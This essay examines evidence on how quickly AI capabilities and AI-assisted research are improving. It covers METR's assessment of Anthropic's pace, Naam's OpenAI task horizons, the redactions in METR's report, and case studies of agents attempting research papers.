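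But impossible tasks can't easily explain the slow growth from June to October. If their share had stayed the same, the 80% horizon would have been a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, and both would have doubled at the same rate. Impossible tasks could explain the slow growth only if their share rose, perhaps because researchers gave newer models more speculative jobs.

The comparison also depends on whose time the companies count. METR bases its horizons on how long tasks take people new to a project. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison, such people needed 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's 12 minutes refer to the time its own researchers would need, an outsider might need 1 to 3.6 hours for the same tasks. Naam's 33-fold gap would then shrink to about 2-fold to 7-fold, before accounting for impossible tasks.

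Much of the gap may therefore come from how people measured the two horizons, though some of it is surely real, given METR's own results on messy tasks. Naam's figures are good evidence that a model with a benchmark horizon of 8 hours can't necessarily be left alone with a day's work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR assessed the speed of improvement at Anthropic, whereas Naam had only a few months of OpenAI's figures to judge speed by. METR staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

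Mowshowitz quotes METR's description of its access on his blog, thezvi. Anthropic shared benchmark scores for its internal models, data on pretraining and reinforcement learning, and figures on computing power, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. It withheld a few items as too sensitive, and the interviews did not cover some topics. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. The assessment is therefore an independent analysis of Anthropic's records.

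METR mainly used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, to compare score growth before and after October 2025. The measure could include models the public had never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

METR concluded that the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. It also drew on evidence other than the benchmark scores, and the underlying estimates vary a good deal.

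| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times |
| Figure in the system card for Haiku 5.5, without the newest models | 1.7 times |
| Other assumptions in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

The main estimate's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Changing that last assumption produces the range of 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. METR also gave two possible reasons for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would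 exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Even the lowest of these figures, a factor of 1.1, is evidence against flat capabilities, because it would mean that models were improving slightly faster than in a period when their scores were already rising steadily. It is uncertain whether progress has sped up, but if it had stopped, the factor would be close to zero.

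Skeptics have a better reply, which concerns the kind of task the index covers. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the faster pace might apply only to well-specified tasks, and not to "messy" ones. METR also listed possible errors in the other direction. According to the German version of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR saw evidence that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in real-world effects. Naam found the opposite, although he was looking at other companies.

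### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, but only for October 2026, because other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress doubled, an 80% share means that it would have risen to 1.2 times its earlier level without AI, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). If the pace rose to only 1.3 times its earlier level, the same share means that AI would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast.

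The least certain part of the assessment is how much of the speedup came from AI. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about this. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried many more of their ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest cause.

Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects on their own work. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October. According to The Indian Express, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers. Another reason for caution is that the programmers in METR's 2025 trial misjudged how AI affected their productivity.

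But a 12-fold gain for individuals would be compatible with a doubling for the company. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work of building a model 12 times as fast and doesn't affect the rest, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The whole process then goes

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2.0

times as fast. Even if AI did its 55% of the work instantly, the process would be only about 2.2 times as fast.

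The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a more general version of this argument. He was responding to a chart published in September, in which Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Claude did none of it fully autonomously. Narayanan objects to inferring an "intelligence explosion" from such a chart, because handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things. He expects people to remain a bottleneck, since they will still have to do the work that is too hard to specify as a task.

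He also warns that individual researchers can become more productive without science as a whole moving faster. METR's assessment partly addresses this concern because it covered the quality of the resulting models as well as how much work Claude did.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence but not METR's main conclusions. METR could say where a missing item affected those conclusions, but not what the item was. It added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine them.

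Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That reason is plausible, particularly if the redacted evidence describes training methods, but readers have to trust METR's judgment on the points where they would most like to see the data.

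Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors like to hear that progress is accelerating. But its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down, so a doubled pace would be awkward for him. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. Brinsa writes that the private version of that report gave a central estimate just under 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

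In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought these models might already have crossed the level at which Anthropic had planned to treat AI's role in research as an early warning.

### Agents on whole research projects

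Researchers outside the companies have also tested AI on research work. In two case studies published in July 2026 as *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers intended for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents could not have memorized the answers from published versions, and the original researchers could judge the results.

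The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Narayanan, whose group did the study, says it showed weaknesses in the agents' creativity and judgment. He adds that AI might overcome these weaknesses soon, so his argument about bottlenecks doesn't rely on them.

Two papers are too few to give a success rate. The original authors may also be hard to please when someone answers their question differently, though they are best placed to find mistakes. The study fits METR's November finding that its staff could use none of the AI-designed tests. In both cases, models could carry out technical work but could not produce a result that experts wanted. Neither result includes an older model for comparison, so neither can show whether AI is getting better at open-ended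 research.

Even so, the engineering shows that the models of 2026 can do work that earlier ones could not. GPT-4 could not have done all the engineering for a research paper. Its 80% horizon on METR's programming tasks was 37 seconds, meaning it could complete tasks that take a person about that long with 80% reliability. A skeptic can still say that the hard part of research has barely changed.

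METR has also measured research ability in dollars. On the NanoGPT speed contest, in which people look for ways to train a small language model in less time, it found an "expenditure horizon" of between $0 and $3,300 for six models. The contest is a useful compromise between benchmarks and open-ended research, because entrants choose which ideas to try but the results are easy to measure. The range suggests that models differ greatly at this kind of work. It is weaker evidence about their judgment, since entrants don't choose the goal or the measure of success.

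### How a short horizon can grow quickly

Naam's figures and METR's don't conflict, because a 12-minute horizon is a level of ability and a doubled pace is a rate of change. If models' horizons on messy research were always one thirty-third as long as on benchmarks, the research horizon would grow just as fast as the benchmark horizon but trail it, as METR's 80% horizon trails its 50% horizon. The lag would be five doublings, or 18 months at one doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, a 12-minute horizon would reach 2 hours after a year and 8 hours after about 19 months.

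OpenAI's figure of 12 minutes is about 20 times GPT-4's 37 seconds on METR's tasks, although those tasks are cleaner than real research. If the same ratio of 33 had applied to GPT-4, its 80% horizon on messy work would have been about one second, so it could not have done any of this work reliably. Even the figure Naam uses against the forecasters is therefore evidence of a large improvement since 2023.

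A ratio that keeps growing would support the skeptics, because progress on benchmarks would then be bringing less and less progress on real work. Naam says this happened at OpenAI between June and October. He was already skeptical in September that AI would soon improve itself at an ever faster rate (Naam 2026, *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). If progress on real work stayed slow for several years, his position would be well supported, even if every benchmark horizon kept doubling.

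The ratio might have grown for a few months because researchers gave a better model messier tasks of the same length, just as users in general give better models harder jobs. The internal horizon would then rise slowly even though the model had improved a great deal at the tasks people gave it in June. Naam may also be right that training on checkable answers helps less with work that is hard to check.

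OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by saving a sample of the tasks its researchers gave to AI in June and having both the June and October models attempt them. The researchers who set the tasks would grade the results without knowing which model produced each one, and record which tasks proved impossible. Anthropic could do the same without revealing how it trains its models, since it would need to publish only the two success rates.
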